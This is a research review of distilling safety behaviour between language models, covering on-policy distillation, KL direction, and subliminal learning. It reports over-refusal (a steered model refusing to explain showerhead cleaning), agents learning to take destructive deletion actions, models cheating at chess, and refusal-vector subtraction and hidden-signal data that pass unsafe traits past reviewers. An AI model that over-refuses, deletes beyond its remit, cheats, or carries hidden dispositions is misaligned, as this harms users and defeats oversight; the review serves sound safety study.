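The target model first samples a response y to a prompt x. The source model then reads the prompt and the response without writing anything itself. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software compares these probabilities with the target model's own. It adds up the differences along the response and adjusts the target model's weights to reduce

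L = Σₜ D(q(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where q is the source model, π the target model and D usually a KL divergence. The updated target model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

This procedure exposes the target model's own errors. Suppose the target model begins three in ten responses to harmful requests with "Sure, here is", and the source model never does. A dataset of the source model's responses then contains no example of what to do after those words. In on-policy distillation, the source model grades responses with that opening, so the target model learns to avoid the opening and also learns how to continue if it still produces it.

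Grading by the source model helps only if that model can judge text it would not have written. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that when a response begins unsafely, the grader's guidance collapses later in the response.

Fu and colleagues tested whether training on fresh responses from the target model (on-policy training) works better than training on a fixed set. The source was the original model, given a safety instruction that the target model did not see. Compared with fine-tuning on the models' own stored responses, on-policy training lowered the average harmful-response rate across five models by nearly five points, to 12.5%, and cut refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts by about six points, to 11.3%. Reasoning scores averaged 67.9%, three points higher than with stored responses and almost as high as before training. The gain was clearest against jailbreaks that supply the first words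 of a harmful answer, which succeeded on R1-Distill-1.5B 14.3% of the time after training on stored responses and 3.6% after on-policy training. But on-policy training did worse on three of the five models against an attacker that kept rewriting its prompts.

Part of the advantage may come from a better instruction. Fu and colleagues chose theirs from 30 candidates because it most often turned the original model's harmful answers into safe ones. The stored responses were generated with Lee and colleagues' instruction. In a separate test of three instructions, the more often an instruction made harmful answers safe, the safer the trained model became.

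### Forward and reverse KL

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖π), which averages over what the source model would write. The reverse KL, KL(π‖q), averages over what the target model would write. On-policy distillation can use either at each token, so the direction of the divergence is a separate choice from which model writes the text.

In a hypothetical example, a source model has three ways to begin its response to a harmful request. Two possible target models differ from it in opposite ways.

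| Model | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – |
| Target A | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Target B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL is lower for A, because B has almost lost an opening that the source model often uses. Reverse KL is lower for B, because A often uses an opening that the source model avoids. If "Sure" leads to a harmful answer, B is safer, and its only drawback is less variety. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives this reason for choosing reverse KL in safety training: the target model doesn't have to learn every acceptable refusal, but it should stop giving unacceptable answers.

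Reverse KL has a weakness when the desired behavior is rare. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derive how strongly each divergence pushes up the score of a token v:

forward: q(v) − π(v)

reverse: π(v) × [ln(q(v)/π(v)) + KL(π‖q)]

Suppose the source model begins a refusal 99% of the time and the target model 0.1% of the time, and each has only one alternative. The forward push is 0.99, but the reverse push is only 0.011 because its formula multiplies by the target model's tiny probability of refusing. Strauss and colleagues saw the same problem when a small model had to learn the names of programming functions released after the model. It learned them quickly with forward KL and much more slowly with reverse KL. Reverse KL should therefore work better for a chat model that already refuses fairly often than for a base model that hardly ever does.

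### How grading whole responses can cause over-refusal

The loss above compares the models one token at a time. Another version, sequence-level distillation, minimizes the reverse KL between their distributions over complete responses. Strauss and colleagues found that the two versions had opposite effects on over-refusal. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmless, with Qwen3-8B as the source. The source model refused only 17.5% of the harmless prompts, but the sequence-level version made the target model refuse nearly all of them. The token-level version reduced the target model's over-refusal and made it refuse more of the harmful prompts.

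The sequence-level version favors openings after which the two models agree. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models agree on how to continue one, whereas a helpful answer leaves hundreds of tokens on which they can differ. Strauss and colleagues prove that the effect on each token is the same as replacing the source model's probability with

q̃(v) ∝ q(v) × exp(−disagreement after v)

where the disagreement is the reverse KL over the rest of the response. Say the source model answers a harmless request 90% of the time, and the remaining disagreement is 10 nats after the start of an answer but 1 nat after the start of a refusal. The weights are then 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ = 0.00004 for answering and 0.1 × e⁻¹ = 0.037 for refusing, so the target model learns as if the source refused 99.9% of the time. The bias shrinks as the target model comes to agree with the source on longer answers, but by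 then it may have almost stopped writing them.

A source model can also become too cautious before training starts. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a source model given written safety principles shifts to short, guarded responses with little variety.

### When the two models split words differently

Comparing two models token by token requires both to split text the same way, and models from different families usually don't. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "ammonium", which is one token for its source model and two, "ammon" and "ium", for a Llama target. If the software pairs tokens by position, then for every pair after this word it compares predictions about different parts of the sentence.

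The models' vocabularies also differ. An older method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), avoids matching words by sorting each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and comparing the sorted lists. But the sorted lists are identical for a source model that gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10% and a target model that gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%.

Shang and colleagues use GOLD, a method that first groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text. If the target model gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" a probability of 0.9, GOLD compares the product, 0.45, with the source model's probability for "ammonium". It directly matches tokens with identical spelling and uses sorted lists only for the rest.

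### Passing on safety from pretraining

Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer safety that survives later changes to a model. Ordinary safety training comes after pretraining, and fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of it. Maini and colleagues had instead built safety into the pretraining of SafeLM-1.7B. They rewrote moderately unsafe web pages with safer wording and more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into educational articles and dialogues containing refusals. SafeLM keeps refusing after further fine-tuning, but it is weak in other respects, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

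The main target model was SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM's counterpart with standard pretraining. It wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM graded them with reverse KL over the target's 16 most likely tokens at each position. The reverse KL term made up 70% of the loss. The other 30% was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and safety examples, so the method was only partly on-policy. Shang and colleagues measured harmful responses, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning every model on grade-school mathematics. The ability score averages four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

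| Model | Safety training | Harmful responses, before | Harmful responses, after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | ordinary, after safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | ordinary | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| | own text, graded by a model with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| | SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| | own text, graded by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
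| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.3% |
| | own text, graded by SafeLM with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.1% |
| | own text, graded by SafeLM with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.1% |
| | own text, graded by SafeLM with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.5% |

Before the mathematics training, all the SmolLM2 models looked safe. Afterward, only the one SafeLM had graded was still fairly safe. Neither on-policy distillation from a source with ordinary safety training nor training on SafeLM's text helped. Shang and colleagues conclude that the transfer needs both a safety-pretrained source and on-policy supervision.

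The evidence for the first requirement is stronger. The experiment with SafeLM's text also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so either change could explain the loss of durability. The evaluation also didn't test for over-refusal. The preserved ability scores suggest that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Transfer to the Llama models was weaker. Compared with ordinary safety training, grading by SafeLM reduced the rise in harmful responses by 57% on SmolLM2, 46% on the smaller Llama and 29% on the larger one. On one of the four benchmarks, JailbreakBench, the larger Llama did slightly worse than with ordinary training, at 18% compared with 15%. The Llama models are bigger, come from another family and needed a different loss, so it is unclear from these results which of these differences weakened the transfer. The method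 of matching tokens matters, because the smaller Llama became less safe with ULD than with ordinary training.

The protection was also limited, because the target model acquired only part of SafeLM's durability. When Shang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful answers, the SmolLM2 model graded by SafeLM gave harmful responses to 51.0% of a separate set of prompts, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. When they replaced a fifth, the difference disappeared, while SafeLM itself remained at 23.2%.

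One example suggests that the SmolLM2 model picked up the style of refusals before it started refusing. Asked for tools to harvest email addresses, it apologized at step 250 of distillation but still named some. By step 500 it refused outright.

### A source that refuses everything

In Shang and colleagues' work, the source model is safer than the target. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) instead used the target model itself as the source, with a refusal vector, built by Arditi and colleagues' method, added at every token. The steered model refused 97% to 100% of 805 harmless prompts, which would make it useless as an assistant. One version declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, calling it harmful to health and the environment. After distillation, the target models refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the same prompts, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before.

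Training used only 100 harmful prompts and compared the two models on only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. To choose the tokens, Li and colleagues had the steered model refuse 160 harmless instructions. At each of the first five to seven positions, they found the 200 tokens whose probability the vector had raised most, in proportion to the unsteered model's, and gave each a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes became the set S. During training, the target model wrote eight responses to each harmful prompt, and the loss at each position was

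Σ π(v) ln[π(v)/q(v)], summed over the tokens v in S

When the researchers counted votes only at the first position, the leading tokens were openers such as "Sorry". When they counted votes at seven positions, reasons such as "illegal" and "harmful" became prominent. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B wrote the text used to choose tokens, line breaks dominated the list, and training on that list raised the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

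The most obvious reason the target model does not copy the source's over-refusal is that the source never grades a response to a harmless prompt during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues caused severe over-refusal by fine-tuning on as few as ten refusals of harmful requests. The small size of the update probably matters too. The loss does not directly train the tokens outside S. For tokens inside S, each term is lowest when π(v) is q(v)/e, or about 37% of the source's probability, so the loss does not train the target to imitate the source fully.

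An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. When they rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which removes that slack, Qwen2.5-7B's average harmful-response rate fell from 1.48% to 0.21%, but its ability score also fell, from 69.2 to 66.1. Comparing the models on the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens also lowered math and programming scores by up to four points. Li and colleagues report over-refusal only for the complete method, so it is unclear which part prevents the source's over-refusal from spreading.

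The result is also less surprising for models that distillation hardly changed, since they had little chance to acquire over-refusal. Distillation cut the harmful-response rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 4.59% to 1.48%, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, not prompts that merely look harmful, such as those in XSTest, so they could have missed over-refusal limited to prompts of that kind. Ability was nearly unchanged when the models always chose the most likely token, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 4.5 points when its responses were sampled at random in the usual way.

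### When a safe source makes the target less safe

A source model with a good safety record does not guarantee a safer target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues wanted to improve refusal in languages that safety training often neglects (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, 2026). They collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them with low-rank adapters. They could not use on-policy distillation because OpenAI does not release o1-mini's token probabilities.

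They tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts and also tested them in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged the responses. O1-mini itself gave harmful responses to 3.1% of the prompts.

| Target model | Harmful responses, before | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only | Mathematics, before | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
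| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

All three models appeared to become less safe, but repeated runs confirmed this only for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rate varied between 11.7% and 13.9%, a range that includes its starting rate. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter gave a similar result. Three larger models (12 to 14 billion parameters) also became less safe.

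Zhang and colleagues partly blame the training responses. A model judge classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject in depth. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini wrote a careful historical answer that placed his policies in the context of his crimes. The fine-tuned Gemma had learned to discuss the subject, but not with the same care. It also condemned Hitler, but went on to list ideas of his that had appealed to Germans.

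Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start and cut Gemma's deterioration by more than half, but the loss in mathematics remained. However, this cleaning removed not only the boundary responses but also the remaining 9.7%, a category that includes irrelevant responses and any that complied with a harmful request. Nearly 3,000 such examples could do considerable damage, so the improvement does not show that careful discussion was the main problem. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, which training only on simple refusals could well increase.

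Better language skills may have contributed to the harm, since a model has to understand a harmful request to fulfill it. In Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, Qwen gave fewer incoherent responses after fine-tuning but more harmful ones.

### Why the outcomes differ

The best-supported explanation is the content of the training responses, because Zhang and colleagues reversed the result on two models by changing only which responses they used. Li and colleagues' steered source model refuses almost everything, so its responses to harmful prompts are consistently refusals. O1-mini's responses were a mix of refusals, discussion and some failures, and fine-tuning trained the target models to imitate all of them.

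It is less clear whether it matters which model writes the text. Fine-tuning on a source model's responses does not usually make models less safe, and SmolLM2 had a harmful-response rate of only 0.31% after training on SafeLM's text. Its safety weakened after the later mathematics training. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models again, so those models' safety might be just as fragile.

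Fine-tuning itself may also have weakened the safety behavior the chat models already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones using only harmless instructions. Gemma-2-2B, whose safety fell most in the multilingual study, complied with 16.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark before training and 51.4% after training on text in its normal chat format. When the training text left out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, it complied with 19.2%. This effect would explain why Gemma remained less safe than at the start even after Zhang and colleagues had cleaned the data. SmolLM2 and the two Llama models in Shang and colleagues' study started from standard pretraining and received their safety training during distillation, so they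 had less existing safety behavior to weaken.

The amount of training also differs. SafeSteer made one pass through 100 prompts at a low learning rate, while the multilingual study made two passes through 28,190. Zhang and colleagues tried lower learning rates and still got no net improvement in safety, so large updates are probably not the only cause.

An open-weight source model would allow a direct test. It could write the training responses for one copy of the target model and grade the responses that another copy writes. If the prompts, the direction of KL and the amount of training were the same for both copies, any remaining difference between them would come from which model wrote the responses.

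## Can responses pass on a disposition they do not show?

In most of the experiments so far, the training responses contained the behavior that the target model acquired. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from responses unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. If a tendency to refuse or comply can spread in this way, developers can't tell what a target model will learn from a source model's responses just by reading them.

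### A love of owls, taught with numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, the source model, a system prompt that made owls its favorite animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a target model, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest without the system prompt. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the target mentioned its source's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the source had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the source wrote code instead of numbers.

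A source model that gave malicious answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects some meaningful hints remained in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying those associated with a trait.

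A hint with an ordinary meaning should help any capable model, so better evidence against leftover hints comes from models that fail to learn from the same data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. Fine-tuning another copy of Qwen on the answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to between 44.1% and 59.8%, depending on which weights the adapters changed. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the same answers and 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen model without the counting skill. Direct training on letter counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

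### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for two models that start from the same weights. Suppose that acquiring a trait has changed the source model's weights by a small amount δ, and that the target model learns to match the source's outputs on an unrelated prompt. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for that prompt. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ, and one step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the target's weights by

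Δθ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the source's own change is

Δθ · δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the target away from the direction the source moved in, whatever the prompt is about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Its preference for owls rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, while its score for a certain number rises by 1 for each unit of either. Training the source to prefer owls moves its weights by (0.2, 0.1), which raises its owl preference by 0.5 and, as a side effect, its number score by 0.3. To match that number score, gradient descent moves the target's weights by (0.15, 0.15), which also raises its owl preference by 0.45. In a different base model, the owl preference might rise by 1 for each unit of the first weight and fall by 2 for each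 unit of the second. The same training on numbers would then lower it by 0.15.

The argument establishes only the direction of the change, and only for small steps. If the number score did not depend on the weights that the source had changed, nothing would carry over. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps. They find that each step contains a part that helps the target acquire the trait, and they treat the other parts as noise that would cancel out over time.

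One experiment tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits and have some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The source network learned to classify digits, and the target network learned only to match the source's extra outputs on random noise. The target then classified 75.2% of digits correctly if it had started from the same weights as the source, but only 9.5% if it had not, about the same as guessing.

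A shared starting point helps but may not be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base language models that differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found transfer between different base models, though it was weak. They warn that some transfer between model families has a simpler cause. In a variant called phantom transfer, the source model answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any mention of its preference. Follow-up work found that the remaining text still contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people and language models could often identify them.

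### What the target model learns from the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain most of the effect with a single steering vector. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the source's activations in roughly the same direction on every input. Fine-tuning on the source's numbers then shifts the target's activations in a similar direction. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the source while it wrote the numbers, the target acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead undid the shift in a trained target, more than half of the preference disappeared.

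This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. When Blank and colleagues steered sources with random vectors, the targets learned those vectors too but acquired no recognizable trait. For four of the 16 animals they tested on Qwen, adding the animal's vector directly did not change the model's preference, and the targets did not learn to prefer those animals either.

A steering vector that makes a model talk about cats also slightly changes which digits it writes. Filtering out the mentions of cats doesn't remove this change. The effect on digits is specific to one model, so a different model trained on the filtered responses can't reduce its training loss by moving toward its own cat vector.

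A vector does not explain all of this transfer. When Dubiński and colleagues used unrelated text to pass on the ability to predict a random neural network's outputs, the target did about as well as their directly trained vector on familiar kinds of input. On slightly altered inputs, the target's R² was still 0.29, compared with the vector's 0.11. But this transfer required the source's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Training on the sampled text alone taught the target the answer format but nothing about the network. So on-policy distillation, which also uses the source's probabilities, may pass on more hidden traits than fine-tuning on finished responses.

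### A fragile effect, or too little data?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is an artifact of low-rank adapters. In their experiments it was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng and colleagues trace this pattern to the use of one learning rate for every adapter size. When each size had a suitable rate, transfer was strongest with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a source model that loved cats, a model with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned model did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Morgulis and Hewitt, in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), likewise found that adapters aren't necessary. They gave the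 source model its preference with a trained vector instead of a system prompt, which made transfer much more reliable.

Penalties that keep a model's weights close to their starting values also increased transfer. A developer might add such a penalty to prevent side effects, but here it would make this hidden side effect worse.

Nief and colleagues' second criticism, which these results do not address, is that the trait can depend on the system prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a source with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With that prompt, the model mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about animals, but with Qwen's default system prompt, it did so in at most 1.0%. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their experiments could not reveal this dependence. A trait that disappears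 when the system prompt changes is more like a response to a cue than a disposition.

### Weakening refusal through harmless answers

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weakened tendency to refuse spreads in the same way. They built refusal vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts, then subtracted them at five strengths while the models answered 1,000 harmless prompts. They dropped any prompt for which the steered or unsteered response was repetitive or failed.

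For each steering strength, they used low-rank adapters to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the steered answers. They also fine-tuned a control copy on the unsteered answers. GPT-4.1 then judged each source's and target's responses to the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench.

The transfer ratio compares the target's loss of safety with the source's. If H is the harmful-response rate and α the steering strength,

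τ(α) = [H_target(α) − H_target(0)] / [H_source(α) − H_source(0)]

where H_target(0) belongs to the control copy. A ratio of 0 means that nothing carried over, and a ratio of 1 means that the target lost as much safety as the source. At the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen and (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama.

| Strength subtracted | Llama source | Qwen source | Llama target | Qwen target | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
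|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The ratio means little when the source has hardly changed. At a strength of 0.05, Qwen's source and target each answered one more harmful prompt than before, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00.

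Qwen's target became steadily less safe as the steering grew stronger, whereas Llama's stayed safe until a strength between 0.15 and 0.20. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is more robust, so a weak signal in the data cannot overcome it. Part of Llama's jump may follow from its source, whose harmful-response rate doubled between those two strengths. The source's rate can't explain the whole difference between the models, because a Qwen source with a rate of 59% produced a target with a rate of 25%, while a Llama source at 45% produced a target at only 5%. But the source's rate on harmful prompts may be the wrong measure, since the target learns only from how the vector changes answers to harmless prompts.

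The rise at 0.20 is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's target there is 17.5% to 34.3%, compared with 0.6% to 7.0% for the control. However, these intervals don't cover differences between training runs, and the study trained only one target per setting. A second run could show a different threshold or a more gradual rise.

Llama's figure of 0.32 is also questionable because GPT-4.1 marked 19% of the source's outputs at that strength as degenerate. The filter removed obviously broken answers from the training data, but the rest may have had subtler damage, and training on damaged text might weaken safety whatever caused the damage. König and colleagues therefore prefer the estimate of 0.25 at the next lower strength, where only 1% of outputs were degenerate. Qwen produced no degenerate outputs at any strength.

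The most important omission, which König and colleagues acknowledge, is a control with random directions. The control copies show that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers did little harm, but not what happens when the answers come from a model whose activations have been disturbed in some other way. If sources steered with random vectors of the same length also produced unsafe targets, the cause would be the disturbance, and the result would have no particular connection to refusal.

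Two other studies make a specific effect more plausible. Blank and colleagues found that targets learn whatever vector steered their source, so a target should also learn the removal of refusal. Dubiński and colleagues ran the missing control, but for a different behavior. They steered a Qwen model to cheat in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win, then trained copies of the original model on number sequences from the steered one. These copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered sources did so in at most 7.3%. Neither study measured compliance with harmful requests, so neither can replace the control for refusal.

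The harmless answers may also have shown the trait openly. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, and subtracting a refusal vector should make both rarer. A target trained on the steered answers might learn to comply from this visibly more compliant text. The filter screened for repetition and failures, so it would not remove this difference. Training the target on number sequences from the same steered sources would eliminate it.

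### Agents that delete files

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as commands that archive or delete a file. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B source on 150 tasks whose correct solution was to delete something. The source then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing records. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, such as "remove" and "wipe", and trained another copy of Llama on the rest.

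They tested the target on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could take either a destructive or a reversible action. One control target learned from a source trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a source trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

| Target model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
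|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained on the biased source's plans | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the models wrote a single plan, the biased source's target chose a destructive action first 34.3 percentage points more often than the model without fine-tuning. Some of that increase did not come from the source's bias, since the random control also rose by 15.2 points. All the fine-tuned sources wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and a target that copies this habit has less chance to consider a safer action.

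In the second setting, the agents could look up information before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated environment. Both controls chose destructive actions first almost as rarely as the model without fine-tuning. The target of the biased source still did so 20.0 points more often than the format-matched control, a difference that is the better estimate of the bias's own effect.

The results varied widely between training runs. In the single-plan setting, the three runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A model judge checked the filtered plans for hidden hints of deletion and removed only one of 1,200. Retraining without that plan raised the lowest result from 8.8% to 27.8%. An average over three such runs is good evidence of an effect but a poor measure of its size. The variation also makes the single runs behind König and colleagues' threshold harder to rely on.

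Dang and colleagues could not find what carries the bias. Style can't explain it, even though a simple classifier could use style to tell the biased source's plans perfectly from the original model's. The controls' sources wrote in the same style, and the controls' targets rarely destroyed anything in the second setting. Copying the visible actions can't explain it either, because the actions in the biased source's remaining plans were slightly less drastic than those in the format-matched plans.

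The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased source's plans and almost none of the controls'. The set of missing tasks could therefore contain information about the source that no single remaining plan does. However, the bias also spread between copies of larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the data.

Despite the bias, the targets almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion. A source that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that rule, but it had also learned the rule less thoroughly. Transfer from Llama to Qwen was uncertain. Three runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, compared with 16.2% for Qwen without fine-tuning.

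### When the data show a narrow fault

In a related phenomenon, the training data do contain bad behavior, but the model goes on to misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues then found it in several model families and sizes. The broad change need not be malicious. In later work by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on outdated bird names from the 19th century sometimes behaved as if they were living at that time. The over-refusal that López-Ávila and colleagues caused by training a model to refuse political manipulation is another case of narrow training having a broad effect.

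A vector trained on one example of insecure code can have a similar effect, and other researchers have linked emergent misalignment to directions in activation space. In both emergent misalignment and Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning, a small change that makes the training responses more likely also affects behavior elsewhere. However, a reviewer could find and remove the insecure code but would find nothing to remove in a list of numbers.

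The two effects also respond differently to restraints on training. Soligo and colleagues kept misalignment narrow by adding a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Feng and colleagues found that such restraints, including a KL penalty in one setting, increased the transfer of hidden preferences. They suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change, which restrained training favors over memorizing the data. It is still unclear why the same reasoning does not hold for misalignment.

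*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) studies both effects under supervised fine-tuning, distillation on the source's text, and on-policy distillation. In its subliminal experiments, the source model determined the direction of the target's change, and the data determined its size. These results suggest that harmless training text can make a target model safer or less safe, depending on which model's probabilities it learns to match.

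### Can style explain these results?

Three findings show that a target model learns more than the visible style of its training responses. Models trained on lists of numbers answered questions about animals differently and cheated at chess, although the lists had no apologies, tone or opening phrases to copy. In the agent experiments, copying the source's style was not enough to produce the bias. In emergent misalignment, the effects of training on code carry over to ordinary conversation.

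A weaker version of the view is still tenable: training mostly brings out something the model already has. Blank and colleagues found that a preference spreads only if the model already has a direction that produces it, and a single vector adds very little to a model. Any chat model with safety training already has such a direction for refusal. The random network was passed on even though no model could have contained it beforehand, but this took 260,000 training examples and the source's token probabilities.

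Acquiring a trait in this way does not always mean acquiring a disposition. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use source models with a preference, such as a liking for owls. A target model that mentions owls more often may have learned to prefer them or only to think of them. The chess experiment avoids this ambiguity because it measures what the model does. König and colleagues' experiment also measures behavior, but on one set of harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether the weakened refusal would persist under a different system prompt.

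In *SafeSteer*, a distillation method, the targets learned from the probabilities of a source that refuses nearly everything, yet they rarely refused everyday requests. This is weak evidence against hidden transfer of refusal, because the targets trained on only 100 prompts and a small part of the vocabulary, while the experiments with numbers used at least 10,000 examples. A direct test would collect the same source's answers to thousands of harmless prompts, keep only the answers with no refusal or warning, and measure whether a target trained on them begins to over-refuse.

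## When is another model's text better training data than the model's own?

A model usually loses less of its other abilities when trained on its own refusals than when trained on another model's. But a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to train on, and most of those are responses to requests it already handles well.

### Gaps in a model's own data

This bias can be strong with SafeChain's filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. If each response is safe with probability α, the filter keeps the prompt with probability α⁵, which is 77% when α is 95% but only 3% when α is 50%. When Lee and colleagues filtered Qwen3-8B's own responses this way, training on them did not make the model safer.

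A filter that keeps only prompts whose sampled responses are all safe discards less data than the average safe rate suggests, because models are consistent on some prompts and erratic on others. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each of 60 harmful prompts from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, and 60.0% of the responses were safe. If every prompt had the same safe rate, all five responses would be safe for 7.8% of the prompts, whereas the actual share was 33.3%. But the prompts the filter keeps are largely ones the model already refuses reliably.

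The same 70-billion-parameter model wrote the SafeChain responses. The prompts started as four groups of 12,500: plain harmful, disguised harmful, and two harmless groups. The dataset retains 8,591 of the plain harmful prompts, 9,297 of the disguised ones, and 11,056 from each harmless group. The total is exactly 40,000, so the researchers may have trimmed the harmless groups after filtering.

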